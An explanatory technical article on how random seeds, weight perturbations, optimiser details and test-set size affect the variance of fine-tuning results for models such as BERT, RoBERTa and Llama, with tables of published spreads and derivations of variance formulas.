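# Why small changes to a pretrained model can alter the results of fine-tuning

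## What is fine-tuning, and what counts as a small change upstream?

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large, general body of data and training it further on a smaller set of examples for a narrower purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model to sort radiology reports, and a software company might fine-tune the same model to answer questions about its product. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a network from scratch, so it has become a common way to adapt a general model to a specific use. However, two teams that follow the same procedure with almost the same pretrained model can end up with models that score differently, or that score the same but disagree on many individual cases.

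### Weights, loss and the two stages of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its layers of simple units pass signals forward, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. The large version of BERT, a Google language model used in much of the research on fine-tuning, has 340 million parameters, nearly all of them weights. Training searches for parameter values that give a low loss, which is a measure of how bad the current values are. For a language model, the loss is usually cross-entropy. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in a text, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A loss of 3.2 nats means the model gave the right token a probability of about 4%, as a geometric average.

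Each training step uses a batch, a small group of examples. The software computes the gradient, which measures how the loss on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Most language models are trained with some version of Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares.

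Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months, billions or trillions of examples, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the base model's weights.

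Pretraining takes far more steps than fine-tuning. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the smaller BERT 25 times, for two million steps each, with 256 text sequences per batch. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large BERT on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence implies another. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so three passes in batches of 16 take about 470 steps. "Upstream" refers to everything that determines the weights fine-tuning starts from, and "downstream" refers to fine-tuning and the task that supplies the score.

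### The parts that fine-tuning adds

A pretrained model rarely has the right kind of output for its new task. BERT was pretrained largely to fill in missing words, while RTE requires a yes-or-no answer. The usual remedy is to add a new output layer with random starting values. In the experiments of Dodge and colleagues, this layer held 2,048 numbers, or 0.0006% of the model. The other weights began at their pretrained values, and training then adjusted all the weights together.

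Updating all the weights of a very large model takes a great deal of memory, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then computes with W + BA (up to a constant factor on BA). If W has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, as in GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers. If the inner dimension of BA, called the rank, is 4, A and B together hold about 98,000.

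A starts at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. The random values still affect B's first update, because the gradient for B is the gradient for the whole matrix multiplied by the transpose of A. In *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) compared this scheme with the reverse, in which B is random and A is zero. Both schemes begin from the same function, but the usual one did better on average. The paper's analysis suggests that this is because it tolerates larger learning rates.

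### Seeds and the training map

Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from an integer called the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. One fine-tuning seed often determines several things. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), for example, it sets the adapter's starting values, the order of the data and its division into batches. A pretraining seed sets the network's original random weights and the order of the pretraining text.

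Hold the recipe constant (data set, learning rate, number of steps), and fine-tuning becomes a map from a few inputs to the final weights:

ω = F(θ, a, π, e)

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, a for the starting values of the added parameters, π for the data order and any other random draws during training, and e for the details of how the hardware carries out the arithmetic. The final weights ω determine a prediction for each test example, and an average over a test set D gives the score, S(ω, D). Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) write training in nearly this form in *The Butterfly Effect*, but with one symbol for all the noise. Using separate symbols makes it easier to say which input an experiment changed.

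The map can be taken literally. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) pretrained small language models so that the seed and the experimental condition determined the whole run, and they checked that the weights at step 199 matched bit for bit on two different machines.

The formula omits one possible input, Adam's running averages. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* that two checkpoints with identical weights can take different next steps if these averages differ, so the full state of a training run is the weights plus the averages. Fine-tuning normally starts the averages at zero, in which case θ is enough, but resuming an interrupted run requires both.

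Running F several times with new seeds gives different scores. The run-to-run spread is the standard deviation of these scores, which is the square root of their average squared difference from the mean. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) use this formula in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* but call it variance. Other researchers divide the sum of squared differences by one less than the number of runs, which makes the spread about 12% larger for five runs.

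Suppose that five runs score 69, 70, 71, 72 and 73. Their standard deviation is 1.4 points. If the last run scores 53 instead, which is the score on RTE from always guessing the most common label, the standard deviation rises to 7.1. A failed run like this differs from ordinary variation between runs, but you can't tell from the standard deviation alone whether the scores include a failed run or just vary widely.

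Sellam and colleagues count three sources of randomness in a score: the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the random sample of test examples. A researcher with a single checkpoint can estimate the effects of the second and third but not the first, and so learns more about that checkpoint than about the procedure that produced it.

### Four kinds of small difference

"Almost the same starting point" can mean several things. The cleanest case is a perturbation, in which θ becomes θ + δ and nothing else changes. Kwok and colleagues copy a network, add a δ of a chosen size to one copy, train both copies on the same batches with the same arithmetic, and measure how far apart they end up. Any final difference comes from δ and how training changed it. They take δ either from random noise in all directions or from the gradient of one fresh batch, which imitates an extra training step. A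 common example in practice is saving a checkpoint at lower numerical precision.

Kwok and colleagues take their title from dynamical systems theory, where the butterfly effect means that a slight change in a system's starting state grows until its later state is quite different, even though fixed rules govern every step. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered it when he restarted a weather simulation from rounded numbers and got different weather. The most extreme case the paper reports in neural networks is a change to a single weight early in training from scratch.

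A second kind of change replaces θ with the weights from another pretraining run, or from another checkpoint, with nearly the same loss. The 25 MultiBERTs differ in both their initial random weights and their data order. Tang and colleagues use families of small models that vary the two separately. People often call such models equivalent, and their losses are nearly equal, but their weights are far apart.

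Speck and Shepard compared models pretrained from eight different seeds. The straight-line distance between the final weights of two seeds averaged 533. Distances in millions of dimensions are hard to interpret, so they also measured the loss along the line between the two models. The loss was about 3.2 nats at both ends and climbed to about 8.1 in between, which means a probability of roughly 3 in 10,000 for the right token. The loss barrier, the largest rise above the value interpolated from the two ends, averaged 4.93 nats. Because of this barrier, the models don't share a basin, a region of low loss that one can cross in a straight line. Some of the separation reflects only the order of the units, since independent runs settle on different orderings, and reordering a network's units along with their connections doesn't change the function it computes.

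A second arm of the same experiment shows how much the apparent size of a change depends on the measure used. Speck and Shepard repeated each run with one of the 256 rows of text replaced in a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536. By the end, the distance between the weights of the altered and original runs was 235, or 44% of the distance between seeds. The loss barrier between them was only 0.15 nats, or 3% of the barrier between seeds, so the weights had moved a long way but stayed in the same low-loss region.

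Models with equal loss can still make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. During training, these probabilities first became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, though the smaller models never fully reconverged.

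The third kind of change is a new set of random values for the added parameters, or a new data order. This is strictly a downstream change, because θ stays the same and only a or π differs. It is included here because researchers have studied it most (Dodge and colleagues alone ran 2,100 fine-tuning trials) and because it provides a baseline for judging upstream changes. An upstream difference matters in practice to the extent that it changes results more than a new seed would.

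A new data order also differs from a perturbation because it pushes the two runs apart at every step, while a perturbation happens only once. Liu and colleagues compared the two in pretraining. Two hundred steps after a slight perturbation of the weights, the updates of the two copies differed on average by about half the length of an update. With different batch orders, they differed by 1.43 times the length of an update, close to the square root of 2 expected for two unrelated updates of equal length.

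The last kind, an execution difference, changes only e. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01 after rounding. A graphics processor adds thousands of terms in parallel, in an order that can vary with the chip or the software version, and similar rounding differences can enter at every training step. Each is tiny, but F determines whether their total stays tiny.

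### What can change as a result

Any of these differences might change the final weights, the individual predictions (or the behaviour, in a model that writes text) or the average score. Models with identical weights make identical predictions, apart from rounding differences, and models with identical predictions get identical scores. The reverse is not true, because reordering a network's units changes its weights but not its predictions, and models that make different predictions can have the same average score.

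Zhou and colleagues illustrate the second point with two imaginary runs. Each is right on 60% of the test examples, but they are both right on only 20%, the smallest possible overlap. Real runs disagree less. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on a set of yes-or-no questions with five seeds. Accuracy averaged 85%, with a spread of about a quarter of a percentage point, but any two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. This share is called the prediction disagreement, and average accuracy doesn't measure it.

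Liu and colleagues found a starker case in pretraining. They took a model with 77 million parameters partway through training, perturbed the weights of one copy by a nominal 0.00001, and trained both copies on the same batches for 200 steps. The copies had almost the same loss, but their first choice of next token differed in 35.7% of cases. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 56.0% because as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. They attribute these changes to near-ties, where the model is almost undecided between two tokens and a tiny change swaps which one ranks first while barely affecting the loss. In generated text, one swapped token then alters everything after it. However, they had picked an especially sensitive checkpoint. The same perturbation 2,000 steps later changed none of the 200 answers, and in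 a model about twenty times larger, the first choice changed in only about 2.3% of cases.

Scores also depend on the test set. Two models can score the same on in-distribution data, which resemble the fine-tuning examples, but get different scores on out-of-distribution data, which depart systematically from those examples. It is therefore more useful to ask which small changes affect which outcomes, and by how much, than to ask whether fine-tuning is sensitive to small changes.

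## How much do scores move when only the fine-tuning seed changes?

In 2020, Dodge and colleagues drew attention to how much a new fine-tuning seed can change a score, and much of the later work starts from their results. In 2,100 runs, they fine-tuned the large BERT on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. Besides RTE, they used MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST (whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative).

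### A grid of seeds

Earlier researchers had generally let one seed control both the new output layer and the data order. Dodge and colleagues gave each its own seed and ran every combination, 25 by 25 for the three small tasks and 15 by 15 for SST. The rest of the recipe, including all the pretrained weights, stayed the same throughout. The table gives the run-to-run spread in points on a scale of 100. (CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, here multiplied by 100, on which guessing scores 0.)

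| Task | Training examples | Runs | Spread over all runs | Average spread with the output-layer seed fixed | Average spread with the data-order seed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 625 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 625 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 625 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST | 67,000 | 225 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

On the small tasks, these spreads are larger than many published improvements. The best RTE run scored 77.3, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model, which makes comparing methods by their best runs unreliable.

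The output-layer seed and the data-order seed contribute about equally to the variation in scores, and neither contributes much alone. Fixing the output-layer seed on RTE lowers the spread only from 6.9 to 6.6. Since variance is the square of the spread, differences between initialisations account for at most about 9% of the variance on RTE, and differences between data orders for about 6%. The highest share on any of the small tasks is about 20%, for initialisations on CoLA. Most of the variance comes from how the two seeds combine, or from randomness outside both, such as execution differences. The grid has only one run per pair of seeds, so it can't separate these two sources.

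The scores on MRPC and RTE form two peaks, one for runs that worked and one for runs that failed, rather than clustering around their average. The failed runs scored near 75 on MRPC and 53 on RTE. Some CoLA runs failed in the same way. Scores on SST, which has far more training data, had a spread of less than a third of a point.

Dodge and colleagues also asked whether some seeds are better than others. They compared the best and worst seed of each kind on each task and found a statistically significant difference in all eight cases. This test finds significant differences too easily, because the best and worst of 25 seeds will look different even if all 25 are equally good. After a strict correction that multiplies each p-value by the number of possible pairs (300 for 25 seeds, 105 for 15), only two of the eight differences remain significant, those between initialisations on MRPC and between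 data orders on SST.

Their claim that some initialisations do well on every task has better support. Initialisation 12 came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If the four rankings were unrelated, the chance that any of the 15 initialisations common to all tasks would reach the top two on the small tasks and the top three on SST is about 0.15%. Nobody had predicted this pattern in advance, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested five seeds, including the reputedly lucky 42, with RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks and found none that was good on all of them. However, each seed also set the data order, which doesn't carry over from one data set to another, so their experiment could easily have missed a good initialisation.

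### What happens in a failed run

The effect of failed runs on the spread depends on how many there are and how low they score. If a share p of runs fail and score g points below the others, the failures alone produce a spread of

g × √(p(1 − p))

On RTE, a gap of 17 points and one failure in five runs would give a spread of 6.8 points, almost all of the spread in the grid. Under the formula, the spread is largest when half the runs fail and shrinks as more fail, so a low spread is a good sign only if the average score is also good.

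Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, examined why fine-tuning runs fail. They count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than that of always guessing the most common label. At the time, researchers mainly attributed such failures to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what the model learned before, or to training sets that were too small.

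To test the first explanation, Mosbach and colleagues measured how well models from three failed and three successful RTE runs could still fill in missing words. The failed models had become much worse at it, and the successful ones had also become worse, but by less. Restoring the pretrained weights in the top 10 or so of the failed models' 24 layers was often enough to bring the ability back. In the failed runs, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of one half. This means the failed models never learned RTE, so learning it can't have caused the forgetting.

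To test the second explanation, they cut the training sets of CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (a question-answering task) to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned with 25 seeds on each. With the usual three passes over the data, which take only about 190 steps at this size, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as the full data set would have required, no run failed on MRPC or QNLI and only one failed on CoLA, though average scores were still lower than with the full data. Small data sets had caused failures mainly because people trained on them for too few steps.

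Failed runs differ from successful ones in their gradients. The gradient for a lower layer passes back through all the layers above it, and each one rescales it. If it shrinks at each layer, almost none of it reaches the bottom of the network. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. Mosbach and colleagues compared a failed RTE run with a successful one. In the successful run, the lower layers' gradients were small for about 70 steps and then grew, and by the end they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. In the failed run, only the top layers kept receiving large gradients. This also explains why the forgetting was concentrated in the top layers, which kept changing while the rest barely changed.

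They also mapped the loss on a plane through the pretrained, failed and successful weights. The failed model was in a valley where the loss was still high, and a ridge separated it from the successful model. Further training would have had to cross that ridge to reach the successful model.

A larger model is not necessarily more stable across seeds. The smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned with the same recipe, did not show this instability in earlier work or when Mosbach and colleagues checked it.

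### A missing correction in Adam

One cause of the failures turned out to be a missing step in the optimiser. Adam updates its two running averages, m for the gradients and v for their squares, as follows:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

Here g_t is the gradient at step t, and the usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The optimiser then moves each weight by α × m_t/√v_t, where α is the learning rate. (A tiny constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, makes no difference to the argument.)

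Both averages start at zero, so both are too small at first. The original version of Adam corrects for this by dividing m_t by 1 − β₁^t and v_t by 1 − β₂^t. BERT's creators left the correction out, and several widely used software libraries copied them. Mosbach and colleagues show that including it is equivalent to replacing α with a smaller learning rate:

α_t = α × √(1 − β₂^t) / (1 − β₁^t)

At the first step without the correction, m is 0.1 times the gradient and the square root of v is about 0.032 times the gradient's size, so the weight moves by 3.2α instead of α. The excess grows at first because m approaches its proper size much faster than v does. Uncorrected steps are about 6.6 times too large at step 12, 3.2 times at step 100 and 1.3 times at step 1,000.

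The standard recipe partly offsets the oversized steps by raising the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10% of training. On RTE, which takes about 470 steps, this warm-up ends around step 47, when uncorrected steps are still 4.6 times too large. A nominal learning rate of 0.00002 then acts like 0.00009, nearly twice the highest rate that Mosbach and colleagues tried in their search. Steps are still about 60% too large at the end of an RTE run. QNLI, with 105,000 examples, takes nearly 20,000 steps, so almost all of its training happens after the excess has disappeared.

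Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the large BERT with and without the correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small tasks. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. With it, scores varied much less between seeds across the tasks, and the training loss fell faster and also varied less. They call the omission the main cause of the failed runs that earlier researchers had seen on small data sets.

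### Spreads before and after the repairs

Dodge and colleagues dealt with failing runs by stopping them early. On CoLA, for example, they could tell halfway through the first pass over the data which runs would fail. With enough computing power for 20 full MRPC runs, their best plan was to start 41 and, after 30% of training, continue only the 11 most promising. Stopping runs early saves computation but doesn't make the fine-tuning procedure more reliable.

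Mosbach and colleagues restored Adam's correction, kept the learning rate at 0.00002 and trained for 20 passes instead of 3. They compared this recipe with the default one and with Mixout, a stabilising method from Cheolhyoung Lee and colleagues. At each training step, Mixout resets each weight to its pretrained value with a certain probability, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The table shows the mean and spread over 25 seeds.

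| Recipe | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 51.9 ± 20.9 |
| Correction and 20 passes | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

The default recipe's spread on RTE looks moderate only because most of its runs probably failed. Its mean is below the 53 points a model would get by always guessing the same label. Mixout has a larger spread there but is clearly better, since more of its runs worked. The repaired recipe has both a higher mean and a smaller spread. But its best RTE run scored 71.1, against 74.4 for the best Mixout run, so its higher mean comes from avoiding bad runs.

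The default spread on CoLA is 25.6 here and 10.1 in the grid of Dodge and colleagues, although the two recipes were nearly the same. A modest difference in the failure rate could explain this. If failed runs score 0 and successful ones about 63, a failure rate of 3% gives a spread of around 10, and a rate of 21% gives around 26. When failed runs score so far below the others, it's more informative to report how many runs failed and the spread among the rest.

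Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of longer training from that of the correction. With the correction and three passes, RTE averaged 69.5 with a spread of 2.5 over 20 seeds. Training longer raised the average to 72.3 and reduced the spread to 1.9. It made little difference on MRPC and CoLA, which already take more steps. The benefit was largest on tasks with the fewest steps. On MNLI, a large inference task that they cut to 1,000 examples, longer training raised the average from 52.2 to 67.5 and reduced the spread from 4.2 to 1.1.

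They also found that part of the instability lay in the pretrained weights. They gave new random values to the top one to six of BERT's 24 layers, and to a small layer that summarises the input, then fine-tuned as usual. This raised the average score on all the tasks with three passes and usually reduced the spread. On RTE the average was 72.6 with a spread of 1.6, and the worst runs improved more than the best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the top layers had become too specialised in the pretraining task to be a good starting point for another.

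Most earlier stabilising methods made little difference once the optimiser was fixed. Zhang and colleagues retested several of them with the corrected Adam and three passes over the training data. Mixout scored 90.4 ± 1.4 on MRPC, against 90.8 ± 1.3 for plain fine-tuning. On STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, it scored 89.2 ± 0.4, against 89.0 ± 0.6. With a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, the RTE score was 69.6 ± 2.1, against 69.5 ± 2.5 without it. They conclude that such methods may have been compensating for the missing correction. Fine-tuning on MNLI first did help, raising the RTE score to 81.8 and lowering its spread to 1.7. But this requires a lot of extra labelled data, and MNLI and RTE both test inference.

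Scores still vary between seeds after all the fixes. Mosbach and colleagues followed ten successful RTE runs for 20 passes through the training data and found that their accuracy still differed when their training loss was almost zero. They attribute this to differences in how well the models generalise to new examples, since all of them fit the training data equally well. Some of the remaining variation may also be noise, because RTE's development set has only 277 examples and a single answer changes accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

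### How large the spread is now

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) repeated Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa-large experiments with ten seeds instead of five. They also fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B, which is about nine times larger, with LoRA adapters. Their tasks come from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

| Task | Training examples | Spread, RoBERTa-large | Spread, Llama3.2-3B with LoRA |
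|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 250 | 3.95 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 400 | 16.83 | 5.17 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 2,490 | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 2,500 | 16.67 | 2.77 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| WiC | 5,428 | 2.77 | 1.58 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 7.35 | 1.62 |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 13.30 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

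Spread tends to fall as the training set grows, but the correlation is weak for RoBERTa (−0.39). The two RTE rows, for example, use the same task with about 2,500 training examples, yet one spread is 11 times the other. In the five-seed version, where the contrast was just as large, Zhou and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00001 for GLUE's RTE and 0.00002 for SuperGLUE's. This difference in learning rate is a likely cause, though they didn't test it separately.

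Failed runs probably account for the largest spreads in the table. On MultiRC, Zhou and colleagues report an average recall (the share of correct answers that the model marked as correct) of 68%, with a spread of 38 points. Four runs near 85% and one that marked no answers as correct would produce almost exactly those figures.

Results on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, show that five seeds can be too few to measure the spread. The spread was a quarter of a point with five seeds but 7.35 points with ten, and the average fell by 2 points. One run about 24 points below the other nine would explain both changes. If one run in ten fails, five runs will include no failure 59% of the time.

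LoRA on Llama had the smaller spread on 10 of the 12 tasks. Bui and colleagues think this is likely because LoRA trains so few parameters, about 2.3 million here. But they changed the model, its size and the fine-tuning method all at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which change made the difference. The gain in consistency was also mostly in the average score rather than in individual predictions. On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, the spread fell from 16.7 points to 2.8, but prediction disagreement fell only from 30% to 28%.

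Large spreads also appear in ordinary applied work. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds on each of four data sets about which arguments persuade people, with between 3,900 and 14,000 examples per set. They scored the models by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right). The spread in F1 ranged from 13 to 21 points across the data sets. On one data set, from an online debating forum, accuracy was 51% with a spread of only 2 points, while F1 had a spread of 15. A model that has learned little can be right about half the time whether it labels many arguments persuasive or few, but its F1 depends heavily on how many it labels persuasive. Gong and colleagues note that they did not search for good training settings, so these figures describe an untuned baseline on hard tasks.

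*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adapting a newer and smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with three seeds each on five reasoning tasks. Training used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, so the seed also affected which answers the model sampled during training. LoRA had spreads of 0.8 to 1.6 points across seeds. Soft prompts, which are trainable vectors placed before the user's text, had spreads of up to 2.7 points. The paper's own method, ART, leaves the model unchanged and trains the pixels of an image that accompanies each question. Its spread was similar on most tasks but reached 7.4 points on a test of tool use.

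ART's largest standard deviation, 11.6 points, came from a different model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on school mathematics problems. Two of the three runs scored 47.3 and 47.6, while the third scored 27.4 because it never learned the required answer format. The third run still did far better than the model had before training, so it didn't strictly fail, but it increased the standard deviation as a failed run would.

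When the fine-tuning recipe suits the task, scores today often vary by only a fraction of a point between seeds. *Dependency Reasoning for Aspect Sentiment Quadruple Prediction* (2026) fine-tunes a small set of parameters in Llama-3-8B and reports spreads of 0.13 and 0.08 points across five seeds on two sets of restaurant reviews. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) reports 20 seeds of a Turkish BERT that detects stigmatising statements about stuttering. The 95% confidence interval for its average F1 on three classes runs from 73.27 to 73.81. Single runs vary much more than their average, and this interval implies a spread of about 0.6 points between runs.

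When scores differ by only a fraction of a point, the seed may not be the main source of variation. In *AQLoRA* (2026), six runs of the small model phi-1.5 with different seeds had a spread of 0.25 points. Three runs with the same seed still varied, with a spread of 0.24, because the software didn't fix the order of arithmetic operations. Execution differences alone therefore produced about as much variation as a new seed. A spread estimated from three runs is also unreliable. In the same experiments, the variance of one method appeared to be 71 times that of another with three seeds per method, but the ratio fell to 1.9 with four seeds and 1.2 with six.

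Very small adapters on small models still vary a lot between seeds. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 60 million parameters to turn questions into database queries, using three seeds. Full fine-tuning scored 70.3% with a spread of 0.8 points, while LoRA scored 31.3% with a spread of 6.3 points at rank 2 and 55.7% with a spread of 3.6 points at rank 16. Faulty training data can have a similar effect on much larger models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes runs of Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped, in which training could either withstand the errors or collapse depending on the seed.

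Some of the variation that people attribute to adapters comes from their settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, using the same 15 seeds for both. When learning rates were fixed in advance, the two methods' spreads in scores on a BERT-type model differed fivefold. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, a few of them far below. When learning rates were selected for each method, every LoRA run scored within one point of full fine-tuning's median.

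## How much of that spread is noise from a small test set?

A test score estimates how often a model would be right on new examples of the same kind, and the estimate is less precise when the test set is small. On RTE's 277 examples, three more lucky guesses raise the score by more than a percentage point. Two fine-tuning runs can therefore differ by a few points on the test set and still be equally accurate on new examples.

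A trained model h gets a share err_S(h) of a test set S wrong, and would get a share err(h) wrong among all the examples that could have gone into S. The variance of err_S(h) over repeated runs is the test-set variance, and its square root is the run-to-run spread that researchers report. The variance of err(h) over the same runs is the distribution-wise variance, which is above zero only if some runs really produce better models than others.

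Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, showed how to estimate the distribution-wise variance and found that it is close to zero for ordinary image classifiers. The subtitle of the first version, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), called variance between runs "harmless and inevitable". Both descriptions need qualifying, especially for fine-tuning.

### Lucky seeds on the other half of the test set

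Jordan trained a small ResNet, a common image-recognition network, from random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. There were 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 passes over the data). After 64 passes, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a spread of 0.15 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. That is a large gap on CIFAR-10, where less than a point separated the two best methods for most of the benchmark's history.

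To find out whether the high-scoring runs were better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on both. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, but this correlation had almost vanished after 64 passes. The best quarter of runs on one half then beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, and the single best network on one half was no better than average on the other.

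### Errors as coin flips

Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test example i wrong. Suppose that errors are independent, meaning that a run's mistake on one example tells you nothing about whether it will get another wrong. The number of mistakes is then a sum of separate coin flips, each with its own bias, and the variance of the score on n examples is

variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An example adds nothing to the sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and adds the most, 0.25, if half the runs get it wrong.

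Suppose a test set has 277 examples, like RTE's, and every run gets 200 of them right, while each of the other 77 is a fair coin flip. The average score is then 86%. The number of correct answers has a variance of 77 × 0.25 = 19.25, so its standard deviation is about 4.4 examples, or 1.6 points. Among 25 such runs, the best would typically score about 3 points above the average, even though all the runs are equally good.

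The formula fits Jordan's longest runs well. It predicts a spread of 0.145 points after 64 passes, and the measured spread was 0.149. Independence also holds for nearly every pair of images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both images right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

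If the measured variance is larger than the formula predicts, mistakes must cluster by run, so that a run that gets one example wrong is more likely to get others wrong too. Such a run is a worse model. Jordan proves that this excess, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of the distribution-wise variance:

distribution-wise variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [measured variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

After 64 passes it gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The distribution-wise variance is therefore about one twentieth of the test-set variance.

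Rerunning a recipe on a fixed test set doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation data noise, and uses prediction noise for the variation that comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Another 277 questions might include 190 that every run gets right instead of 200, and then all the scores would fall together. In the example above, data noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points and prediction noise 1.6. Their combined standard deviation is 2.1 points, because the variances add. A small spread across seeds therefore doesn't guarantee that the average score would be similar on a new test set.

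### Why some variance is unavoidable

Jordan traces the test-set variance to a property of the training procedure called class-wise calibration. It means that when a given share of training runs put a group of examples in some class, the same share of those examples belong to that class. For example, among images that 30–40% of networks label as cats, 30–40% should show cats.

Consider a set of yes-or-no questions to which 70% of runs answer yes. Under calibration, yes is the right answer to 70% of them. A run goes wrong by answering yes when the truth is no (0.7 × 0.3) or no when the truth is yes (0.3 × 0.7), which makes an error rate of 42%. The variance of a single answer across runs is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, exactly half the error rate. The same ratio holds whatever the share of runs answering yes, so if the distribution-wise variance is negligible,

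test-set variance ≈ error rate / 2n

Jordan tested this prediction on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in every possible way. It matched the observed spreads almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). With k classes, the variance is at least the error rate divided by kn.

If every run of a procedure gave the same answers, the procedure could be calibrated only if those answers were all correct. A calibrated procedure that makes mistakes must therefore produce runs that disagree, and their scores on a finite test set will usually differ. By contrast, a simple linear classifier has a spread below 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 because it has a single best solution and makes the same mistakes in every run. So low variance isn't always good, and high variance is inevitable only to the extent that the procedure is calibrated.

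Calibration doesn't always hold. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), which introduced the property, proves that under calibration the prediction disagreement between two runs equals their error rate on average, so people could estimate a model's errors without labelled data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when such an estimate would be most useful, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels.

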